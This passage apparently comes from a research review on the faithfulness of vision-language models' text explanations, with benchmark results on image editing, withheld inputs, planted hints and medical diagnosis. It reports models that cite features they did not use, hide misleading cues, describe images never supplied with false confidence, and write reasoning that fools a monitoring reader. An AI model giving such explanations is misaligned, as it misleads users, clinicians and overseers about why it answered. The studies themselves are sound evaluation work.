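| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
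| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The models' answers generally matched the edited images more often than their explanations did. After one edit, Gemma's answer fitted the new image 62% of the time and its explanation 46% of the time, so it sometimes updated the answer while still citing a feature that was no longer there. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

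A model can also fail because it misreads the edited picture, so 0.60 does not mean that 60% of explanations are faithful. If the model misidentified the soccer ball as oval, then "the ball is oval" may be an accurate account of why it answered "rugby". In a similar case, in which a racket's strings were removed, Ding and colleagues write that the model may have misunderstood the image or relied on its expectations. Another of their experiments suggests that misreading is common. When they asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many axles the vehicles in 48 driving scenes had, it was right 69.0% of the time on the original pictures and 34.5% on edited ones.

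The score also depends on the language model that extracts the features and judges the replies, but barely on the image editor. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 or 0.61 with Qwen3-235B as the judge, depending on the editor, and 0.54 or 0.53 with GPT-5.2. Five identical runs of the whole benchmark gave an average score of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean little, but this variation is too small to bring any model close to 1.

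The choice of judge mattered more in the 2025 version, which had 120 tests and five models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. The lower score would have tied it with the next two models, which both scored 0.56 in the main comparison. The difference may be partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from the same model family.

Another weakness is that the judge receives the editing instruction and the model's replies, but not the picture. If the instruction asks for a round ball and the editor paints one that still looks oval, the judge will mark "oval" as wrong. The pixel check may not catch this, because it measures where the picture changed, not what it changed into. To find out how much this matters, Ding and colleagues had two people review 128 edits. The pixel check matched one reviewer's judgment of whether an edit was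 valid in 90% of cases and the other's in 95%, while the reviewers agreed with each other in 87%. Both reviewers could score 100 of the edits. They gave the same score to 88, and the automatic score matched theirs on 83 of those. For everyday pictures, the automatic version is a fair substitute for human raters.

Dropping failed edits is harder to defend. The second try fixes only about a fifth of the edits that fail at first, and the rest are never scored. Some features are also much easier to edit than others. An editor can turn a red car blue, but it would be hard to make a lopsided mole symmetrical without also changing its border and colours. Explanations that cite shapes, relations or absences may therefore be dropped more often, and these are the features where words have the clearest advantage over a saliency map.

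### When either feature would have been enough

In the 2025 version of the test, a small change to a feature that the explanation cites as decisive had to produce a predictable change in the output. This is too strict. Suppose a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Without the headlights, the picture still shows a car, and the model should still classify it as one. The 2026 version accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the headlights.

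Evidence in pictures is often redundant in this way, as in the goldfinch photograph that Shitole and colleagues studied. Redundancy can completely hide the real reasons for a prediction from a tester who changes one thing at a time. For example, a classifier might answer "melanoma" whenever the border is irregular or there are several colours, and "nevus" otherwise.

| Border | Colours | Answer |
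|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Several | Melanoma |
| Smooth | Several | Melanoma |
| Irregular | One | Melanoma |
| Smooth | One | Nevus |

Smoothing the border doesn't change the answer, and neither does evening out the colours. A tester who tried each edit separately would conclude that neither feature mattered, although the classifier used nothing else. The tester has to make both edits together to see the dependence. Testing every combination of n features takes 2ⁿ pictures, including the original, so two features need 4 and five need 32. Ding and colleagues compromise by using a chain of edits, which for two features covers three of the four pictures, including the one with both features changed.

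Because the test accepts unchanged answers, a model can pass with an explanation that cites features it didn't use. For example, a vision-language model might have learned to rely on a ruler, like the classifier described earlier. It answers "melanoma" and cites the border and the colours. When the editor smooths the border, the model answers "melanoma" again because the ruler is still there, but now cites only the colours. The judge awards the full score for this edit, although the border had no influence on either answer. The edit that also evens out the colours might reveal the inconsistency, but only because it leaves none of the cited features intact. If the explanation had named three features and the test altered two, the model could have passed throughout. Ding and colleagues accept this limit. They treat a failure as evidence against an explanation, but take a pass to mean only that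 these edits revealed no inconsistency.

Measuring the probability as well as the answer would help. In the concept bottleneck model for moles, correcting the border score sharply lowered the melanoma probability but left the label unchanged, so a test of answers alone would have found no effect. Probabilities can be measured for ordinary classifiers, but they are less useful when each of two features on its own pushes the probability almost to 1, or when the model returns only text.

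### Withholding a whole input

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, remove or restore an entire input, such as a picture or a text, and compare the result with the model's own prediction of it. This method uses neither an image editor nor a judge.

One of their tasks is to name a film's genres from its poster and a plot summary. The model first receives only the poster. It names the genres, predicts which genres it would name if it also had the summary, and indicates whether the poster is enough to settle the question. The researchers then supply both inputs, and the model answers again. Suppose it answers "drama" from the poster and predicts the same answer with the summary, but then answers "drama, romance". It predicted no change, but its answer changed. Repeating this over many films shows how often the model predicts a change and how often its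 answer actually changes, without anyone having to interpret the explanation.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks. Two tasks are mathematical and present the same problem as text and as a picture. Another asks questions about a driving scene, with the views from six cameras split into two sets of three. Since the researchers could withhold either of the two inputs, there were 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 settings.

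| Task | Predicted change (median) | Actual change (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Symmetry of a function | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, restoring the input changed no answers at all.

On the mathematical tasks, predicting no change was reasonable because the text and the picture contain the same information. The answers changed anyway because the models could read one form better than the other. The film result is more informative because a poster and a plot summary contain different evidence. The models seldom warned that their input was insufficient, but their warnings were usually right. In the median setting for films, the answer changed after 77.6% of the warnings, but only 13.9% of the changes had come with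 a warning.

The models also gave poor accounts of their earlier answers. After receiving both the poster and the summary, they were asked what they would have answered from each one alone. Their responses implied that the summary alone would have produced the same answer, and the poster alone would not, for 48.8% of films, but the true figure was 25.5%. Their answers depended on having both inputs for 38.0% of films, but their responses implied this for only 14.3%.

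The results for the driving questions fit the distinction between a justification and an account of the mechanism. Annotators had marked which camera view contained the evidence for each question. When a model's statements identified one set of cameras as decisive, that set contained the evidence in 97.3% of cases. In tests of the model's behaviour, when only one set reproduced its answer, that set contained the evidence in 86.9% of cases. The models were thus better at naming the relevant evidence than at depending on it, though with only 55 questions Javadov and colleagues treat this as a small probe.

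Further checks addressed three possible objections to the main result. First, the instructions said that repeating the current answer is normal when the missing input would add nothing, which might have discouraged the models from predicting a change. Without that hint, the median predicted change for films rose from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models retested, but across four alternative wordings, actual change still exceeded predicted change in 52 of 64 settings. Second, asking for a self-report can itself change an answer. When the same form of request was used before and after restoring the input, the median actual change for films was 71.0% or 60.6%, depending on the form, against a predicted 8.8%. Third, counting any difference between two lists of genres as a change is strict, but a looser rule still gave an actual change of 62.9%.

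The result is solid, but it concerns only whole inputs. It can show that a poster affected the prediction, but not whether its colours, its lettering or the faces on it did.

### Describing images that were never supplied

The most extreme version of the test removes the image without telling the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about pictures to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmarks often include, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

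Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose several kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. The diagnoses were heavily biased towards disease, and melanoma was among the most common for skin photographs. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a melanoma diagnosis with convincing visual reasons.

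Mirages can also lead to correct answers. On six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the visual material. The questions contain more clues than their designers intended. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A grader who compared them with human explanations would have given them good marks, although the model could not process images.

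GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the instructions said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. This suggests that answering as if the image were there is different from ordinary guessing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looked for the difference inside two open models and found that a simple linear classifier could pick out mirage-type answers from the models' internal numbers. The results suggest two causes: in some cases the model behaves as though it had visual content that the image doesn't support, and in others it answers from patterns in the text.

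None of this shows that models ignore the images they are given, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that it does. The behaviour also depends on the model and the instructions. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) gave nine newer commercial models a plain grey image, a question about a lesion, and instructions that allowed them to request a better image. All nine responded with a request, and none reported a lesion.

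### Erasing the disease

The same nine models did much worse on real images from which the lesion had been erased. Gurram and colleagues took 219 medical images, including colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays and brain scans, in which experts had outlined a lesion. A program erased the lesion and filled the gap to match its surroundings. The models then answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image showed a polyp. They still reported the finding in 41.1% (gemini-4-argon) to 61.6% (gemini-3.8-flash) of the edited images.

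An edited image can differ from the original in more than the lesion, so the researchers made a control edit as well. The same program filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is the difference

gap = share of erased images where the model denies the finding − share of control images where it does

If a model says it can't decide, that also counts as a denial. The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or that answers "absent" whenever it detects traces of editing. A perfect model would score 1. The best of the nine models, gemini-4-argon, had a gap of 0.589 − 0.119 = 0.470. The lowest gap was 0.269.

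The control edit doesn't guarantee that the erasure worked. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images without knowing which images had been edited. They still saw the finding in 16 of them, perhaps because part of the lesion or its effects on nearby tissue remained. On those 16 images, the nine models reported the finding 64.6% of the time, which may often have been correct. On the 20 images that the specialists accepted as free of the finding, the models still reported it 43.3% of the time. The sample is small and more radiologists are still reading the images, but incomplete erasure evidently explains only part of the result. Incomplete erasures could also go unnoticed in tests where no expert looks at the edits, because an automatic check like the one in the everyday-picture benchmark would confirm only that the right area had changed.

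Editing also leaves traces that a model can learn to use. A classifier trained to find them could usually tell control-edited images from untouched ones, even where specialists had difficulty. When Gurram and colleagues trained a model on erased images without control edits, it partly learned that an edited image means no lesion. It then reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent after a program not used in training had edited another part of the image. Adding control edits to the training lowered this to 16.0%.

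These questions ask only for a yes or no, so they test the answer and not an explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) also examined the text of the responses. They gave three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model 400 medical questions, first with the right image and then with a different one from the same collection. Between 68% and 74% of the responses made claims about visible features, using words like "irregular" or "upper". In 38% to 43% of all responses, the model made such a claim and gave the same answer for the wrong image. Zafar and colleagues count all of these as unfounded visual reasoning, but some must be legitimate, because the answer to a question such as whether the liver looks normal may well be "yes" for both patients.

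Choosing the replacement image by its label removes this difficulty. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* swapped X-rays between patients. If the new X-ray has the opposite label, a correct answer ought to change. In the four systems that responded meaningfully to the image, only 48% to 60% of correct answers changed. Another system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question whatever the X-ray showed. Because swapping patients changes the whole image, it can't show which feature an answer depended on.

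A full medical version of the test would use features taken from the model's own explanation, as the everyday-picture benchmark does, along with control edits and expert readers. Rio-Torto and colleagues did part of this by covering the regions that their generated sentences referred to. One obstacle is a shortage of tools. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), chest X-rays are the only kind of medical image with both expert-marked regions and a publicly available editor that can alter one region realistically. That project uses the editor to select test cases, keeping an X-ray only if editing the marked region changes the model's answer. This confirms that the region affects the answer before any explanation is checked against it.

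Training a model on edited images can improve its results on such images without improving them on untouched ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model this way, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, with a gap of 0.758. They also tested it on 103 pairs of untouched colonoscopy frames, each pair taken from the same video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. Its gap on these pairs was 0.243, the same as before the training.

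## Testing an explanation by what it predicts and what it omits

Testing an explanation by editing a feature it cites requires a realistic edit, and can miss a cause the explanation omits, such as the ruler beside the mole. Other tests don't edit the cited features. Some measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In others, researchers deliberately add a cause of the prediction to the input and check whether the explanation mentions it.

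### Predicting the model's other answers

If a model labels a mole "melanoma" and cites its irregular border, a reader will expect a less alarming answer for a similar mole with a smooth border. Simulatability is how well someone who has read the explanation can make such predictions. Observers may predict well without any explanation, so researchers measure the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

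Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers for 100 moles and gets 80 right without explanations and 86 right with them. The gain is 6 points, out of a possible 20. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation) = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30

Explanations that made every prediction right would score 1, and explanations that made the predictions worse would score below 0.

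Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model also explained its answer. Five models then predicted the original model's answer for another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 7,000 pairs of records, the explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and normalised gains of 0.11 to 0.37.

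An explanation might improve an observer's predictions only by teaching the observer about heart disease, without revealing anything about the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations led to better predictions, even when the other model was stronger, so they contained some information about the model that a capable outsider did not supply. In the dermatology system, GPT-4V was such an outsider because it explained another model's label.

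Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. Its answer was to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, its answer was to swerve, even though the numbers were still equal.

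How much explanations help also depends on the questions and on the observer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) altered yes-or-no general-knowledge questions by replacing a key term with a related one, changing "all" to "some", challenging an assumption or adding a fact. Explanations written after the answer raised prediction accuracy by an average of 31.5 points for a weaker predictor and 15.6 for a stronger one. The stronger predictor had less room to improve. Without an explanation, it was already right on 62.7% of the questions with an added fact, compared with 40.5% for the weaker one. The predictors could also decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. People who made the same kind of prediction about GPT-4 also did better with its explanations.

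*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own explanations with text made from feature attributions, the scores a saliency method gives to parts of the input, in a reading-comprehension experiment. GPT-5-mini predicted how three small models would answer a new question about the same passage.

| What GPT-5-mini received | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
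|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Reworded evidence was more fluent than a quoted sentence but much less useful. Some of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage rather than about the model. The Llama model's reasoning raised exact predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also raised predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which also showed that the passage could not answer a new question about when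 that office was founded. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions, step-by-step reasoning had no advantage over explanations written after the answer.

All three studies used text inputs, so their results support text explanations of image predictions only indirectly. The cat-and-horse experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues tested simulatability with images, but the explanations it used were saliency maps.

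Related inputs are harder to choose for images than for patient records, which can differ only in age. Two photographs of moles differ in many ways, most of which the explanation doesn't mention. A predictor that sees the second photograph may also diagnose it directly, which raises its accuracy without the explanation and leaves less room for the explanation to improve it. Both problems are smaller if the pictures are simple drawings and the explanation is an exact rule.

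### Rules that models state and break

*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) asked vision-language models what share of an object's pixels must be a colour for the object to count as that colour. It then showed the models line drawings with between 0% and 100% of the object coloured in and asked what colour the object was. The threshold a model states predicts its answer for each drawing. If the threshold is 50%, the model should call an apple that is 20% red "white" and one that is 60% red "red".

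The drawings showed objects in their usual colours, the same objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, and plain shapes. For objects with a strongly associated colour, GPT-5-mini's answers broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. In one response, it gave a threshold of 50%, described an apple's pixels as "predominantly white", and answered "red". All of the five models except Claude Opus 4.6 named a colour for 15% to 25% of such objects when the drawing contained no colour.

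Poor estimates of the coloured area explain only part of this. GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated it, but GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it closely and still broke their rules. The rules also shifted with the picture, which makes them poor predictors of the next answer. Qwen3.5-9B's average threshold for familiar objects rose from 30% when the drawing had no colour to over 60% when it was fully coloured. GPT-5's thresholds moved much less.

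The researchers also tested 173 people and concluded that people do follow their rules, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the models. People who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings put it at 60% on average, but they switched to the colour name at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute the difference to a known tendency to overestimate coloured areas by 10% to 20%. Even an error of 20 percentage points would raise 33% to only 53%, which is still below the stated threshold. People's answers were over 80% consistent with thresholds inferred from those same answers, but thresholds inferred this way are bound to fit fairly well, and the main results for the models don't use them.

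The comparison between objects and shapes is more convincing. When the amount of visible colour was equal, the models followed their rules less often for objects in their usual colours than for shapes. The difference was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the others. For people, it was about 2 points and could have been chance. Knowing that an apple is usually red evidently influenced the models' answers, and a rule about pixels omits that influence.

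### Cues that an explanation should mention

Testers can detect omissions more easily if they plant a possible cause of the answer themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for language models that write out their reasoning before answering. As *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* describes it, they added a biasing cue to the input, such as a suggested answer. Testers compare the model's answers with and without the cue. If the cue changed the answer, a complete explanation would mention it, so an explanation that leaves it out fails, as in the word-insertion test. A weakness is that the model may not identify the cue as a cue, in which case its explanation could hardly mention it.

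Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, applied the test to mathematical problems with diagrams. The whole problem was inside the picture, so the only other information was a misleading hint, for instance that a Stanford professor had indicated answer B. They measured the hint's effect as

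effect = share choosing the hinted answer with the hint − share choosing it without the hint

If a model chose B in 10% of attempts without the hint and 45% with it, the hint's effect would be 0.35. The researchers used only problems that a model usually solved without a hint. Hints that directly gave an answer consistently influenced all four models tested.

Another model then read the reasoning and looked for signs of this influence. In one version of the task, it was told that there might have been a hint. In the other, it wasn't told about hints, as a user normally wouldn't be, and had to judge whether the answer relied mainly on text or on the picture. Models trained specifically to reason were more likely to mention the hint, so the informed reader often detected it. But their long, fluent reasoning also made a hinted answer look as if it came from the diagram, which misled the uninformed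 reader. The other models' shorter reasoning mentioned hints less but contradicted the picture more often.

In a separate experiment with 18 models, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues stopped each model's reasoning at successive points and measured the probability of each answer. Models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within its first few steps. Later steps mostly reinforced that answer, though models trained to reason corrected themselves more often. So even when a model writes its explanation before its answer, the answer may already be largely settled.

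Explanations are less likely to mention cues in the picture than cues in the text. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models which of two objects in a photograph, each in a coloured box, was closer to the camera. The text cues included a written hint and asterisks around one answer. The visual cues included a hint printed on the image, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left or right positions. They checked explanations only where a model was right when the cue pointed to the correct answer and wrong when it pointed to the other.

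Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason mentioned text cues more often than visual ones, and they almost never mentioned the thicker box or the positions. The other models hardly ever mentioned any cue. Some reasoning supported the correct answer but abruptly ended with the other one, a reversal that could warn a careful reader. These reversals were less common with visual cues.

The researchers also tested models on two image collections with built-in shortcuts. Models classifying birds as water or land birds often acknowledged using the background. When they judged whether celebrities had blond hair, which is more common among the women in the collection, no model acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it. The groups contained different photographs, so something besides gender may have caused part of the gap in accuracy.

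Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A model would then be more likely to admit using a lake to identify a water bird than using gender to identify hair colour. They have not tested this. If they are right, a model that diagnosed melanoma from a ruler in the image would probably cite the lesion's border instead, and readers would not learn about the cues they would most object to.

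A model can mention a misleading cue in its explanation and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) showed 50 scenes to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which could correctly name a polygon's colour in each. In one condition, they marked a wrong answer in the image. In a second, they also added text recommending that answer.

| Misleading cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
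|---|---|---|
| Marks in the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks in the image and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model made far fewer silent errors but gave the wrong answer more often. Of the 49 explanations it gave for wrong answers, 35 mentioned the text but not the marks. A test that accepts any mention of a cue would pass these 35, even though they omit the marks, which were enough to mislead the model in 44 of the scenes. Asking the model to give evidence and acknowledge cues didn't reliably help. In 40 scenes tested both ways, silent errors fell from 6 to 0, but the model still followed the cues in 39.

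The pattern varied between models. In small tests of commercial models, an OpenAI model followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, but its explanations never mentioned them. A Google model followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes, and its explanations mentioned them every time. The questions and procedures differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

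In a further experiment, Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL on 50 photographs with recoloured objects and misleading cues. They replaced the model's reasoning with different texts before it answered and counted the correct answers.

| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 |
| The model's reasoning with the misleading cues | 3 of 50 |
| Its reasoning from the same picture without cues | 30 of 50 |
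| Only its answer from the picture without cues | 38 of 50 |
| Its reasoning without cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

If changing an explanation changes the answer, that doesn't show which part of the explanation was responsible. Replacing the reasoning changed the answer, but stating the answer alone worked better, and the reasoning without the answer had almost no effect. With the answer removed, though, the reasoning was mostly generic strategy, so more informative reasons might have had an effect.

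### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Planted cues reveal only the omissions that testers thought to check for. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) instead measure how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are parts of the input and the payout is the probability of the model's output.

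Take a model that receives a photograph and a question, and suppose the probability of "melanoma" is

- 0.5 with both hidden
- 0.6 with only the photograph
- 0.7 with only the question
- 0.9 with both.

Adding the photograph raises the probability by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes after the question. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The question adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes after the photograph, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.40, the total increase from 0.5 to 0.9. The photograph's share is 0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5%, and the question's share is 62.5%.

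In practice, the method divides the picture into patches and the text into words or parts of words. With p parts there are 2ᵖ combinations to try, so the researchers sample 2p + 1 of them. An explanation has many words, and they repeat the calculation for each one, rescale the contributions so that their sizes add up to 1, and average them. For four models with seven billion parameters each, they obtained these results on 100 questions about pictures:

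| Model | Text's share in the answer | Text's share in an explanation written afterwards | Similarity of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

The image contributed more to the explanations than to the answers. This resembles the system by Park and colleagues, which used different image regions for explaining than for answering. A user who reads a detailed description of the image may conclude that the answer came from those details, when most of the measured contribution came from the text. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was much smaller in the newest, mPLUG-Owl3. A high share for text also doesn't mean that a model didn't use the image, because hiding the question removes the task.

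The last column is a measure called CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank had introduced for language models. It is the cosine between the two lists of contributions: 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the contributions to the answer "melanoma" are 0.1 from the border, 0.6 from the ruler and 0.3 from the question. For the explanation "irregular border", they are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Then

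CC-SHAP = (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3²) = 0.21 / 0.46 = 0.46

(The denominator is normally the product of the two lists' lengths, which are equal here.) The low value shows a mismatch even if nobody suspected the ruler. But the score doesn't penalise the explanation for omitting the ruler. A model could use the ruler equally for the answer and for the words "irregular border", and still score 1.

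Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that a feature's equal contributions to the answer and the explanation also don't guarantee that both would respond the same way to a slight change in that feature.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Tests that claim to measure faithfulness often disagree. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* compared several of them on the same inputs and found that the share of one Llama 2 model's explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The tests disagreed even more on BakLLaVA's answers about pictures: all of its explanations passed when the test cut its reasoning short, 31% passed when the test inserted words into the question, and none passed when the test paraphrased the reasoning. The tests disagree partly because they look for a changed answer, and it is hard to tell automatically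 whether a reworded free-form answer means something different.

Parcalabescu and Frank's more basic objection is that all such tests measure only self-consistency. A model's answers and explanations could match even if it produced them by separate internal routes, or contradict each other even if it used the same route for both. They regard consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They think this limit also applies to CC-SHAP, although they consider that test a step closer to the model's workings because it traces outputs back to inputs.

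Balasubramanian and colleagues doubt that consistency is necessary. A language model can hold inconsistent beliefs, so an explanation might correctly describe why it gave one answer and still fail to predict the next. In the moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 might have applied the principle of inaction the first time and something else the second. A single contradiction can't rule that out, but systematic ones, such as the models' extra rule-breaking on familiar objects, are harder to explain this way.

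Researchers who test behaviour reply that they claim to measure only behaviour. Javadov and colleagues compared models' predictions about missing inputs with what happened when the inputs were restored. They call their standard "deliberately behavioral" because both the prediction and the outcome are observable. Mayne and colleagues go further and treat an explanation as faithful if it helps predict the model's behaviour. A behavioural standard is right for many users. A dermatologist, for example, doesn't need to know which internal units responded to a mole if the explanation accurately shows when the model's answer would change.

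The reply is strongest for cases like those already tested. If irregular borders and rulers always occur together in the test photographs, the explanation "irregular border" will correctly predict the answers of a model that uses only the ruler. A behavioural test can expose the error only if someone thinks to use photographs that show one feature without the other. Examining the model's internals might reveal that it uses the ruler before anyone thinks to do that.

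There is some evidence that a cue's effect can be measured inside a model even when the model's explanation omits the cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues studied 13 cases in which Qwen2.5-VL had followed a visual cue without mentioning it. They copied the internal numbers the model had computed just before its final answer into a separate run that contained neither the picture nor the reasoning. The wrong answer's average probability was 46.5% when the numbers came from the run with the cue and 20.7% when they came from the run without it. But the sample is small, and the numbers may encode only a preference for one answer, not the cue that caused it.

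In a stronger test, testers would use the methods for naming internal features to find the units that respond to rulers, then switch those units off and see whether the melanoma probability falls. If it falls and the explanation never mentions rulers, the explanation has left out a cause. Testers could also check whether the words "irregular border" depend on the same units as the diagnosis. Parcalabescu and Frank caution that even then it would be unclear how much the computations behind the explanation and the diagnosis may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

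Outside researchers can rarely attempt this with commercial models, because the companies don't usually provide the internal numbers. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. When Balasubramanian and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini, they could obtain only a summary of its reasoning.

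## Experiments on medical diagnosis

Several trials have tested whether text explanations help people diagnose correctly. Two large trials, one on chest X-rays and one on skin images, compared text with saliency maps and with a prediction alone. Two others gave dermatologists text linked to marked regions of the image.

### Chest X-rays with four kinds of help

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. They knew enough to disagree with an AI, but still had reason to listen to it. Each participant judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20, with different help in each block: the AI's finding alone (such as "pneumonia"), the finding with a Grad-CAM map, the finding with text, or the finding with both. Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present.

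The blocks appeared in random order. The researchers told participants that each block came from a different AI, so that a bad experience with one would not affect the next. In fact, the same classifier made all the predictions. The researchers chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time, with about six wrong predictions in each block. The best fifth of participants earned double pay.

Three radiologists decided by majority vote whether each finding was present and rated how factually correct each explanation was. Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half. Each half included correct and incorrect predictions, which gave four situations.

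| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Less correct explanation | Revealing: its faults may expose the mistake | Confusing: its faults cast doubt on a good answer |
| More correct explanation | Misleading: true statements support a wrong answer | Convincing: true statements support a right answer |

They call the revealing and convincing cases "insightful" and the other two "deceptive".

Overall, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help, because opposite effects cancelled out. When the AI was wrong, participants with text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants with text agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other kinds of help. Agreeing more often helps when the AI is right. When the AI was right but its explanations were less correct,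 participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both.

Factually correct text explanations could mislead participants. When the AI was wrong but its explanation ranked in the more factually correct half of explanations, participants who saw the text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than participants who saw no explanation. For example, an opacity at the base of both lungs can indicate pneumonia or atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), so an explanation can describe the opacity correctly but attribute it to the wrong condition. Making the explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses could therefore make a system more misleading.

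The combination of text and map did best when the explanations were insightful. Accuracy in those cases, estimated with a statistical model, was about 84% with both, 79% with the map alone, 77% with no explanation and 76.5% with text alone. In deceptive cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and by 3.9 points with the combination, though the second drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Over all cases, the combination had no significant advantage. Clinicians can't choose to receive only the insightful explanations, because sorting them requires knowing whether the AI is right.

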